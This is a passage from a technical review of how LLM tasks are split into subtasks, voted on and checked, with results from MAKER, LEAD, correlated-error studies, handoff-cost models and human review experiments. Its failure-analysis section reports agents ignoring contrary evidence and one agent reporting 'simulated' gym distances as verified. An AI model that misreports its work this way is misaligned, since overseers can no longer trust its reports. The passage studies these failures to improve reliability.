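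Isolation generally worked on larger puzzles than the other two methods did, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles. The team's explanation is that a response could start at an easy position and continue correctly through a hard step that the model would have failed if a call had started there.

With isolation, the error rate in Checkers Jumping was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. This happened with 12 or more checkers a side for o4-mini and with 15 for GPT-5.2. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. The usual error in Checkers Jumping was miscopying the board. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out. Language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, which the Towers of Hanoi avoids because each disk has its own number.

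The next table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs. The voting column uses MAKER's rule with a three-vote lead. LEAD, the paper's own method, adds short forecasts. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Checkers a side | Moves | Isolation | Isolation and voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
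| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Voting greatly improved results when the correct answer was the most common one at every step, but otherwise made no difference. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and nearly all with 16, so the failures depend on whether the puzzle contains a position that the model consistently gets wrong, not on the number of moves.

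The comparison includes MAKER's voting but not its red flags. The *LEAD* paper doubts that red flags would catch errors the model makes confidently. But MAKER's strict parser checks for all twenty disks, and a similar parser that counted checkers would reject a board with one missing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on voting alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

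### Looking a few moves ahead

LEAD first samples the next move and spends more only if the samples disagree:

1. The system asks for the next move in as many separate calls as there are checkers a side. If every answer is the same, it accepts that answer.
2. If any answer differs, the model forecasts eight moves from the current position and, in another call, eight moves from the position before it.
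3. The forecast from the earlier position must begin with the move that the system has already accepted. Otherwise the system discards it and draws another.
4. Each forecast counts as one vote on the undecided move. The system continues until one answer leads by three.

GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers a side shows why the earlier position helps. Forecasts that started at that step got it right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for those that started one step earlier and 100% for those that started two steps earlier. The forecasts from one step earlier also got their first move right 74% of the time, which suggests that nearly all their failures began with a wrong first move. LEAD would discard the forecasts with a wrong first move, so almost every remaining vote from the earlier position would be right. A wrong vote from the current position could then cancel a right one but could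 hardly ever put the wrong answer ahead.

With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 52% without the consistency rule, to 28% when forecasts stopped at the undecided move, and to zero without votes from the earlier position.

Solving that puzzle with this method took about 7.0 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 0.46 million for plain isolation. The initial samples, thirteen per step, used about 6 million of those tokens, and the forecasts used only about a million.

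LEAD can also fail at the initial samples. If they all contain the same error, LEAD accepts it without making a forecast. For example, if the model makes the same mistake on 90% of attempts at a step, seventeen samples will all contain it 17% of the time. With a mistake rate of 99%, this rises to 84%.

This false consensus was so common for GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side and Qwen at 16 that the success rate would have been close to zero. The team therefore raised the number of initial samples to 70, drawn from a stored pool of answers, and the 80% and 60% in the table depend on that change. With 70 independent samples, the chance of false consensus falls from 17% to 0.06% in the first example, but only from 84% to 49% in the second. If the model makes the mistake every time, more samples will not reveal it. Each GPT-5.2 solution at 17 checkers a side used 43.5 million tokens, about 21 times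 as many as voting, and nearly all of those tokens were used to generate the 70 samples.

### When all the voters fail together

Voters can also share a mistake because they all read the same misleading document. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how this affects a vote by nine workers on a yes/no question. Normally, each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure raises each worker's error rate to 80%.

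Let $q$ be the probability of a shared failure, and let $H_n(x)$ be the chance that most of $n$ votes are wrong when each is wrong with probability $x$. The majority's error rate is

$$(1-q)\,H_n(0.2)+q\,H_n(0.8).$$

As $n$ grows, $H_n(0.2)$ falls towards zero and $H_n(0.8)$ rises towards one, so the error rate approaches $q$. Krishnamaneni and Kurni give the figures for one and nine votes, and the same formula gives the others.

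| Votes | Majority wrong, no shared failures | Majority wrong, shared failures in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| 9 | 1.96% | 11.57% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% |

Going from nine votes to 25 removes 98% of the remaining errors if workers fail independently, but only about 13% if they sometimes fail together.

Shared failures also make unanimity much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. They raise the chance that a unanimous vote of nine is wrong from about four in a million to 10%, or to 24% if workers are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure.

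This affects which cases a system should send to a checker. Suppose the checker is wrong 2% of the time and the system can check about a quarter of cases. If workers are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, checking the cases with the closest votes works best and lowers the error rate to 7.9%. If they are wrong 90% of the time, that rule gives an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for checking at random and 6.7% for checking unanimous votes first. These percentages are invented, so a team would have to measure how often its own unanimous votes are wrong before adopting either rule.

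A checker that relies on the same misleading document offers no protection. If it is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case leaves 11.8% of results wrong, slightly more than the nine votes leave without a checker.

### The MAKER team's reply

Before *LEAD* appeared, Meyerson and colleagues had called correlated errors an open foundational problem in machine learning and acknowledged that one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. They write that independent samples and red flags were enough for the Towers of Hanoi. For other tasks, they suggest paraphrasing the prompt, adding noise to it, or using a more diverse set of models.

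One argument for paraphrasing the prompt is that a particular wording can put a model into an odd state, so varying the wording would bring the error rate on each step closer to what the model is capable of. This should help when the wording causes the mistake. But if the model makes the same mistake with most wordings, a vote across them will still select it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

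In Checkers Jumping, repeated attempts mostly agreed on the same wrong answer. Different models largely struggled with different steps, so a vote across different models might have got past the hard ones, although the team didn't test this.

Results from other tasks are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer and when both were more accurate, so comparing answers may catch a smaller share of mistakes when the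 models are better.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject claims, programs and solutions. They modeled each verdict as depending partly on a factor shared by all voters and partly on one specific to each voter, and estimated the correlation $\rho$ between voters. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so their verdicts were almost identical. Open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6.

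If each voter is right with probability $p$, even an unlimited number of voters leaves an error rate of

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For voters who are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. Adding voters without end would therefore remove less than a third of a single voter's errors.

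A less correlated partner can also be a less accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In experiments that read the models' judgements from their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with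 one way of reading the activations, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that a vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard set of multiple-choice questions, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

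Even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers fails when every model is wrong. All 67 models that Chen tested on competition mathematics failed the same 5.2% of problems. On GPQA, at least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make mixed panels look safer than they would be on subtasks with open answers.

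### Asking the question differently

A simple way to vary the prompt is to give each call a different role. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a model to use as few steps as possible, another to verify every step and a third to try unconventional methods. Their system solved 84.6% of a set of programming tasks with these roles, and 83.2% when all three copies had the same prompt and differed only through random sampling. Another set of roles scored 83.4%, so the gain is small and may be due to chance.

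Rewording a question may be more useful for exposing doubtful answers than for improving the majority vote. Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 50% to 29%, and the majority chose the same option text in every order on only 35% of the questions. Much of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A system that shuffled the options could catch this by flagging any answer that changed, which is impossible if the options always appear in the same order.

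Gorbett and colleagues use opposite claims in a similar way. For example, they ask two models separately whether sixty-one is larger than seventty-two and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the check can detect it without the right answer. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are consistently wrong and the check finds nothing. Depending on the dataset and the method of judging, the check exposed 30–78% of shared errors in the models' written verdicts.

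For Checkers Jumping, changing the notation may be the most promising option. The *LEAD* paper suggests numbering the checkers, but doesn't test this. With numbered checkers, the model wouldn't have to copy a row of identical letters, which is the likely cause of the mistake and which a paraphrase wouldn't remove.

### Evidence from outside the vote

Another option is to check answers against evidence that doesn't depend on the model's preferences, such as the result of running a program. In Yang and colleagues' system, reviewers who could see such results misjudged 5.8% of programming answers. They misjudged 17.5% of answers to school maths problems, where the evidence was another model's assessment. The difference in tasks may explain part of this gap.

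In 5.5% of the programming tasks that the system solved, every initial proposal had failed when run, and a later call repaired the code using the reviewers' comments. A vote could only have chosen among the failed proposals. On 30 competition maths problems, where there was no program to run, voting lowered the model's score from 70.0% to 56.7%, a difference of four problems.

Without outside evidence, a system can still judge the arguments instead of counting the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes "confabulation consensus", in which many agents reach the same wrong answer through similar reasoning. The paper attributes this consensus to shared training, prompts that push every agent the same way, and the agents' influence on each other. Its method aims to recover a right answer that only a minority of agents gave,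 if they reasoned correctly. This depends on the auditing model recognising the better argument, which is harder if it has the same misconception as the majority.

In the ledger example, five calls might all match the courier's payment to the later £120 invoice because its date is closest. A sixth call given the same two invoices would probably choose it too. A remittance note from the firm's files with the invoice number on it would identify the correct invoice, even if all the calls had agreed on the wrong one.

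## How small should subtasks be, and what is lost between them?

Models often make more mistakes when their context is long, which is a reason to keep subtasks small. But a handoff passes on only part of what the previous call had in its context, and smaller subtasks mean more handoffs. Suppose the bookkeeper mentions at the start of the job that the firm always pays the courier's oldest invoice first. A call that receives only one bank line, the unmatched entries and the matching rules won't include that remark unless somebody adds it to the rules.

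### When a fresh start pays for itself

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put both effects into one formula. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$ when its context holds $c$ tokens, they define the cost of the step as

$$g(c)=-\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

Probabilities of success multiply from step to step, so their negative natural logarithms add. If these logarithms total $G$ over a run, the probability that all steps succeed is $e^{-G}$.

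In the simplest case the cost rises in a straight line with the length of the context, by $\lambda$ per token. The task statement takes up $c_0$ tokens and each step adds $k$, so one long conversation has $c_0+kt$ tokens in context at step $t$. A fresh call that does a single step has only $c_0+s+k$, where $s$ is the length of the note it receives from the previous call. The history therefore costs the long conversation an extra $\lambda(k(t-1)-s)$ at step $t$. Each handoff costs a fixed amount $h$, which stands for whatever the note leaves out. Adding up both effects from the second step to step $L$ gives the advantage of dividing the task:

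$$(L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda kL-\lambda s-h\right).$$

This is positive when

$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an invented ledger job. The statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and each note takes 300. $\lambda$ is 0.000005 and $h$ is 0.02, so a handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The threshold is 21.5, so with 22 or more transactions, one call per transaction is more likely to succeed than a single conversation.

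One transaction per call is not the best size, however. With $m$ steps per call, the growth of the context costs about $\lambda km/2$ per step and the handoffs cost $h/m$ per step. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}},$$

which is about 4.5 transactions here. Working through the formulas for the same job gives these chances of getting every step right:

| Transactions | One conversation | One per call | Five per call |
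|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

MAKER's cost formula favours single-step subtasks more strongly, but it models how often votes agree and assumes that handoffs lose nothing. That was nearly true for the Towers of Hanoi, where each prompt contained the complete position. It has to be nearly true for a task with a million steps, because voting can't recover information lost in a handoff. If each handoff reduced the chance of success by even 0.001%, the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle would be at most about 0.003%.

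If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, $\lambda$ in the formula is zero and dividing the task only adds handoff losses. If accuracy is steady up to some length and then falls, each call should take as many steps as fit below that length.

How quickly accuracy falls depends on the task and on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with no padding and 6% with the most padding, so splitting the task would not have improved the arithmetic. But the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was right in 47 of those 51 responses, so most of the answers rejected by a strict parser would have been correct. In MAKER's trials, by contrast, a broken format often accompanied confused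 reasoning.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on ledgers in which gpt-oss-20b had to keep an exact running balance. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by number. For example, a release returned an amount that the firm had put on hold three to twelve transactions earlier, and gpt-oss-20b had to find that amount in its history or in a handoff note.

One version kept the whole history in a single conversation. The other started a new conversation every five transactions, with a note that gave the balance, the open holds, and the numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Both made one call per transaction and neither checked its answers, so the comparison shows the effect of removing the history, not of separate calls or checking.

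The team measured the cost of history and the cost of a handoff separately:

1. From the runs in one conversation, it worked out how often a step failed at each length of context. The rate rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000.
2. On other ledgers, it ran twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Steps failed 5.2% of the time with the full history and 2.0% with a standard note.

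The note did better because it made the context much shorter. To isolate what was lost in the note, Anchan and Sen subtracted the benefit they expected from the shorter context alone. This left a loss of 0.036 per handoff, or about a 3.5% lower chance of success. With notes about a quarter shorter, the loss was 0.077.

The model predicted from these measurements that dividing the task would start to work better at a depth of 10 transactions. The team ran 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. The table gives the share of ledgers in which every transaction was right and every note passed on the balance unchanged. It leaves out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

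| Transactions | One conversation, predicted | One conversation, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided version also reached the right final balance more often than the single conversation, in 64% of ledgers compared with 49% at depth 20, 18% compared with 4% at depth 50, and 10% compared with none at depth 100. At depth 100 it used about a tenth as many input tokens, because the single conversation reprocessed its whole history at every step. At depth 20 it produced about twice as many output tokens, mostly in notes.

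This is good evidence that a long history hurt performance on this task, but weaker evidence for the predicted crossover. Anchan and Sen ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they never observed the single conversation winning below a depth of 10, and the measurements are uncertain enough that the crossover could be anywhere from 6 to 27. The harm from handoffs is also uncertain enough that it could be zero. They settled the details of the analysis after all the runs, which makes the close match between prediction and result less impressive. The experiment covers only one task and one fairly small model.

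It also tried only one size of subtask. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five ways of dividing the task of deciding how sales tax applies to a transaction. The two divisions with the widest subtasks produced 49 and 56 wrong results, two intermediate ones produced 34 each, and the finest produced 46. With wide subtasks, the first error was often in deciding which country's rules applied. The finest division nearly removed that error, but 39 of its 46 failures began at the last step, where a narrow model call had to reconcile all the earlier results. This was a pilot, so the exact counts mean little, but the pattern fits a trade-off in which the best size is somewhere in the middle.

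### Could one call do just as well?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single call with the same information should do at least as well as a chain of calls. A handoff note comes entirely from the context of the call that wrote it. Anyone with that full context could write the same note and then do whatever the next call would have done with it, so having the full context can't be a disadvantage. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ the note, then

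$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Tran and Kiela state that the proof depends on the single call making perfect use of its context. A model that overlooks a figure on page 40 may do better with a one-page note that includes it. The proof also depends on the note containing only information from the earlier context. If a program runs the code between two calls, or a checker looks up the bank's records, the next call receives new information.

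Tran and Kiela compared a single call with a divided version on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving both the same limit on reasoning tokens. In the divided version, a planner listed the steps, a series of calls carried them out and passed messages forward, and a last call combined the results. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, and the divided version averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 38.7%. The divided version scored higher only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Other arrangements of several calls, such as a debate, nearly matched the single call at the highest limit.

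Some of the losses probably happened in the transfer between subtasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly in one call but wrongly when the task was divided. On 23 of these, the divided version found the right answer but left it out of its final response.

Tran and Kiela damaged the context to weaken the assumption that the model uses it perfectly. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single call still did better, but at 70% the divided version did clearly better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not clearly reverse the result.

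These results suggest that dividing a short task without adding any checks slightly reduces accuracy. They don't conflict with the ledger experiment, because the questions here were short and the models dated from 2025, while the ledger history grew to around 40,000 tokens and later steps depended on it. They also aren't evidence against dividing a task in order to check it, since none of the divided versions used an outside check between steps.

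### When the model makes the split

In the ledger and Towers of Hanoi examples, people decided where to split the task. For most tasks nobody has done this, so the model has to propose the split, and it can introduce a new kind of error by splitting the task badly.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) uses separate calls to Llama 3 70B to split problems, solve the small ones and merge the answers. A splitting call either lists subproblems or marks the problem as small enough to solve. It labels each subproblem, and one subproblem's description can refer to another's result, as in "Reverse the list: {P-1}". A scheduler then has P-1 solved first and inserts its answer. Each call sees only its own subproblem, so the description has to contain everything the call needs.

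If the split succeeds with probability $\phi_d$, the merge with $\phi_m$ and part $i$ with $\phi_i$, the whole succeeds with probability

$$\phi_d\,\phi_m\prod_i\phi_i.$$

Division raises the success rate above $\phi_u$, the chance of solving the problem directly, only if $\phi_d\phi_m$ and every $\phi_i$ each exceed $\phi_u$. Suppose a model solves a problem directly 70% of the time, and its split and merge steps are each correct 95% of the time. With four parts, division raises the success rate to 74% if each part is 95% accurate, but lowers it to 68% if each is 93% accurate.

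Small problems are therefore better left whole. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared division with repeated direct attempts that used a similar amount of computing. On a task that involved joining one letter from each word in a list, division began to help somewhere between 10 and 20 words when the prompt contained only general examples, and between 20 and 50 when it contained examples of the task itself. On a harder task that involved replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, division began to help between five and seven words.

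The formula leaves out the merging call's repairs of earlier mistakes, which did happen. Sometimes the splitting call wrote a reference in the wrong form, so a later call received an instruction to reverse a list without the list itself. Because the merging call had the original problem as well as the partial answers, it could detect the omission and solve the problem itself. More often, a mistake in a subproblem carried over into the merged answer.

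MAKER's developers tried something similar on multiplication, with gpt-4.1-mini in every role. Some calls each propose a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining their answers. Because two good proposals may look different, other calls vote on them, and the first proposal to receive $k$ votes wins. The system repeats this until a problem can't be split further or it reaches a depth limit. It then solves the smallest problems and combines their answers step by step, with a vote on each combined answer. As $k$ increased, accuracy rose to 100% on the test products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on those of two six-digit numbers.

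The developers call this work preliminary. Multiplication has well-known methods for splitting it up, but for a large software change or a legal review, voting among the model calls might keep selecting the same plausible but wrong plan.

### Correct parts, wrong whole

A check on one subtask compares the result with that subtask's instructions, so it will pass a result that follows them even if the instructions are wrong or incomplete. Suppose a firm asks for its profit in euros, and one call converts the sales at January's exchange rate while another converts the costs at June's. Each conversion is correct and passes its check, but the profit is wrong because no instruction required both calls to use the same rate.

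*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a finance experiment in which GPT-4.1 worked through nine stages, from reading a client's mandate to rebalancing the portfolio. Every final portfolio followed the mandate when each stage received correct inputs, but portfolios broke it when each stage used the model's own earlier outputs. The monitoring stage compared the portfolio with the model's own reading of the mandate, so only a final check against the original document revealed the breach. The experiment used one setup, with 33 runs under each condition, and the paper presents it as proof that such failures occur, not as an estimate of how often.

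In mathematics, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could solve the separate steps but failed to combine them into a solution in 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 traced 22–29% of those cases to grading errors, which left 24–37% of all families. Some of the remaining failures came from outlines that omitted a connecting step. A checker that examined only the listed steps would miss the omission.

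*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM agents, describes the same pattern in travel planning, where agents met most individual requirements but rarely produced a plan that met them all.

### Checking the connections

Ordinary programs can detect some faults between subtasks before any model runs. *Lean4Agent* (2026) translates a workflow into Lean and tries to prove that each step will receive what it needs. In one example, a step that composes an answer expects the fields "passages" and "summary", but the previous step produces a record with a different structure, so the proof fails and shows where the mismatch is. The method assumes that a model given suitable inputs always does what its instructions say, so it can't detect a wrong answer from a step whose inputs were suitable.

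A system that divides tasks automatically can write such requirements while dividing them. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), a model turns a task description into a graph of subtasks, each with specified inputs, outputs and checking criteria. These specifications catch missing or malformed results. But if the model misunderstood the task, its criteria will contain the same misunderstanding.

Checks can also cover several parts at once. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* gives the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step writes $2k+2j$ as $2(k+j+1)$, and the fourth follows validly from that false line. Overlapping checks each test whether a group of steps fits together. Both groups that include step 3 fail, and the group without it passes. A failed check shows only that something in its group is wrong, so the error can be traced to step 3 only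 once other checks have cleared the remaining steps. In the profit calculation, one check covering both the sales and cost conversions could compare their exchange rates.

### Ninety-five failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several LLM agents share a job. They traced each failure back to the earliest fault whose effects reached it. Most of the jobs were questions that required web searches, files or code.

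The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Of the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 26% were invented facts or results. In ten runs, the problem was in the first handoff, when a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in seven of these. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

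An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but only four responses removed part of the error and none removed it fully. Usually the agents changed their next action without correcting the underlying false assumption, so the problem returned in another form.

That last result depends heavily on which cases were chosen. Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, and only faults that contributed to the failure, so their sample would include few, if any, errors that agents flagged and fully repaired. The study therefore can't show how often flagging an error leads to its repair. The share of ignored evidence has a similar bias, because runs in which agents used the evidence were more likely to succeed and so be excluded.

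The annotators were separate copies of Claude, which read the complete logs and filled in a form for each run. The team doesn't report how well people would agree with them. For 88 of the runs, there were already human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the mistake within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, and earlier by any number of steps in 42%. An earlier start is not necessarily a disagreement, since a false assumption in a plan can precede the step that acts on it.

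A text search, which needed no annotator, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Checks on the agents' subtasks would have missed this fault.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have caught or prevented each fault. An independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have done so for 74% of the faults, a fixed statement of the task's requirements for 67%, and tests for 21%. Going back to just before the fault and continuing from there would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. Nobody reran the jobs with any of these safeguards. Still, the figures suggest that resampling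 has a limit, since a new answer to a subtask doesn't change the plan behind it.

### Errors that later steps absorb

Successful runs often contain errors too. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, such as a failed tool call or an invented detail. They found at least one in 54.3% of 258 successful runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones.

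A local error is a poor predictor of whether the whole run will fail. If a system flagged every run that contained one, 89% of the flagged runs would be failures, but 86% of all runs were failures. These figures pool nine combinations of system and benchmark with very different success rates, so the signal may be more or less useful on any one of them.

Huang and colleagues sorted the 3,044 errors by what happened next:

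| What followed the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way | 14.3% |
| A managing agent redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 1.4% |
| It stayed in the work unrepaired | 17.6% |
| Minor or unclear, such as a repeated action | 36.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did this annotation. Two people who checked a sample both confirmed 64 of 73 errors it had marked, but they found 21 it missed.

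To test whether local errors mattered, the team reran failed runs from the point of an error, either unchanged or with the faulty step corrected. In four of seven combinations, correcting the step rescued many more runs than leaving it unchanged, with the largest gain from 1% to 47%. In the other three, the difference could be due to chance. On one set of school maths problems, rerunning without any correction rescued 42% of the failed runs, so much of the apparent success of corrections there comes from simply trying again. Gemini also wrote the corrections, and some of the agents ran on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's help rather than from removing the error.

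Most of the repairs in the table happened within an agent that could see its own earlier work. An isolated call that receives only the number 1121 has no sign that the previous call showed uncertainty about it or read the wrong line, so a wrong result that passes its check is less likely to be caught later. In the recursive system, the calls that merged results could repair a broken subproblem because they also received the original question. Passing the original task description along with each result uses some context, but it gives later calls something to compare the result with.

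## What should reach a human reviewer, and does division help them?

Dividing an output can help people find errors in it, at least when the output is a database query. Zhang and colleagues tested DecoVal, their system for splitting a query into separately checked blocks, with 20 students who knew SQL. Each student judged one query whole and another in blocks, without help from an LLM.

### Twenty students and four faulty queries

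The queries were attempts to answer two questions. Half of the students saw the query for the first question whole and the query for the second in blocks, and the other half did the reverse. The team dropped two correct queries that had too few judgements, which left 17 judgements for each format.

| | Whole query | In blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
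| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on a wrong query | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median time on a correct query | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

In nine of the ten rejections with blocks, the student rejected either the faulty block or one that used its result. Students probably took longer to judge wrong queries in blocks because they had to judge every block even after they found an error. In normal use they could stop at the first faulty block.

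If the format made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the gain is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because with 11 judgements the true share of errors caught in blocks could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. With six correct acceptances, the false rejection rate could also be as high as about 40%, so the study can't show that people avoid the extra false alarms that LLM checkers raised on blocks.

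There were only four wrong queries, and the defects that Zhang and colleagues describe each lay in a single expression, such as an integer division that cut off the decimals of an average. The results are therefore little evidence of whether people notice errors in how blocks fit together. The blocks also came with written requirements and descriptions of their inputs, which may have helped as much as the smaller size did.

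### Filtering what an expert reads

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, divide the work differently. A model examines the parts of a solution, and the expert reads only complete solutions that pass. They have in mind research problems for which AI systems produce many solutions, few of them valid, and experts can't read them all. Their system, OSVerify, tries to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing at most a small share of the valid ones:

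1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each part again unless it is already small enough.
2. Separate calls look for errors in the whole solution and in each part. Every call sees the full problem and solution but concentrates on one part.
3. Further calls judge each proposed error 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial.
4. The system takes the proposed error with the most "substantial" verdicts. If their share reaches a threshold, it rejects the solution, and otherwise it passes the solution to the expert.

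The method relies on a specific proposed error being easier to judge than a whole solution. On research-level mathematics, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.90 when judging proposed errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions.

The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. In the voting method, the same model judged the whole solution 16 times.

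| Problems | Voting on the whole | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, university competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, competition | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research | 36% | 58% | 62% |

If a share $p$ of all solutions is valid, and the filter rejects a share $r$ of the invalid ones and $v$ of the valid ones, the expert reads on average

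$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-v)}$$

solutions for each valid one. When 5% of solutions are valid, that is 20 without a filter. With the research-level figures, it falls to about 14 with voting and 9 with OSVerify.

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for this table on the same solutions they tested, so the 5% limit applies to those solutions and isn't guaranteed to hold for new ones. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so 5% is just one or two solutions.

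In a separate test that was closer to actual use, the team set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other problems. They wanted to be 90% confident of rejecting at most 5% of future valid solutions, which meant the threshold could reject no more than one of the 100. On new solutions, OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid ones and 45 of 58 invalid ones, while voting under the same rule rejected no solutions. The guarantee applies only to solutions similar to the original 100. It also doesn't limit how many invalid solutions pass, so the expert still has to catch those.

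Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 of OpenAI's mathematics preprints. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, though the main results held after correction.

### Spending a fixed amount of time

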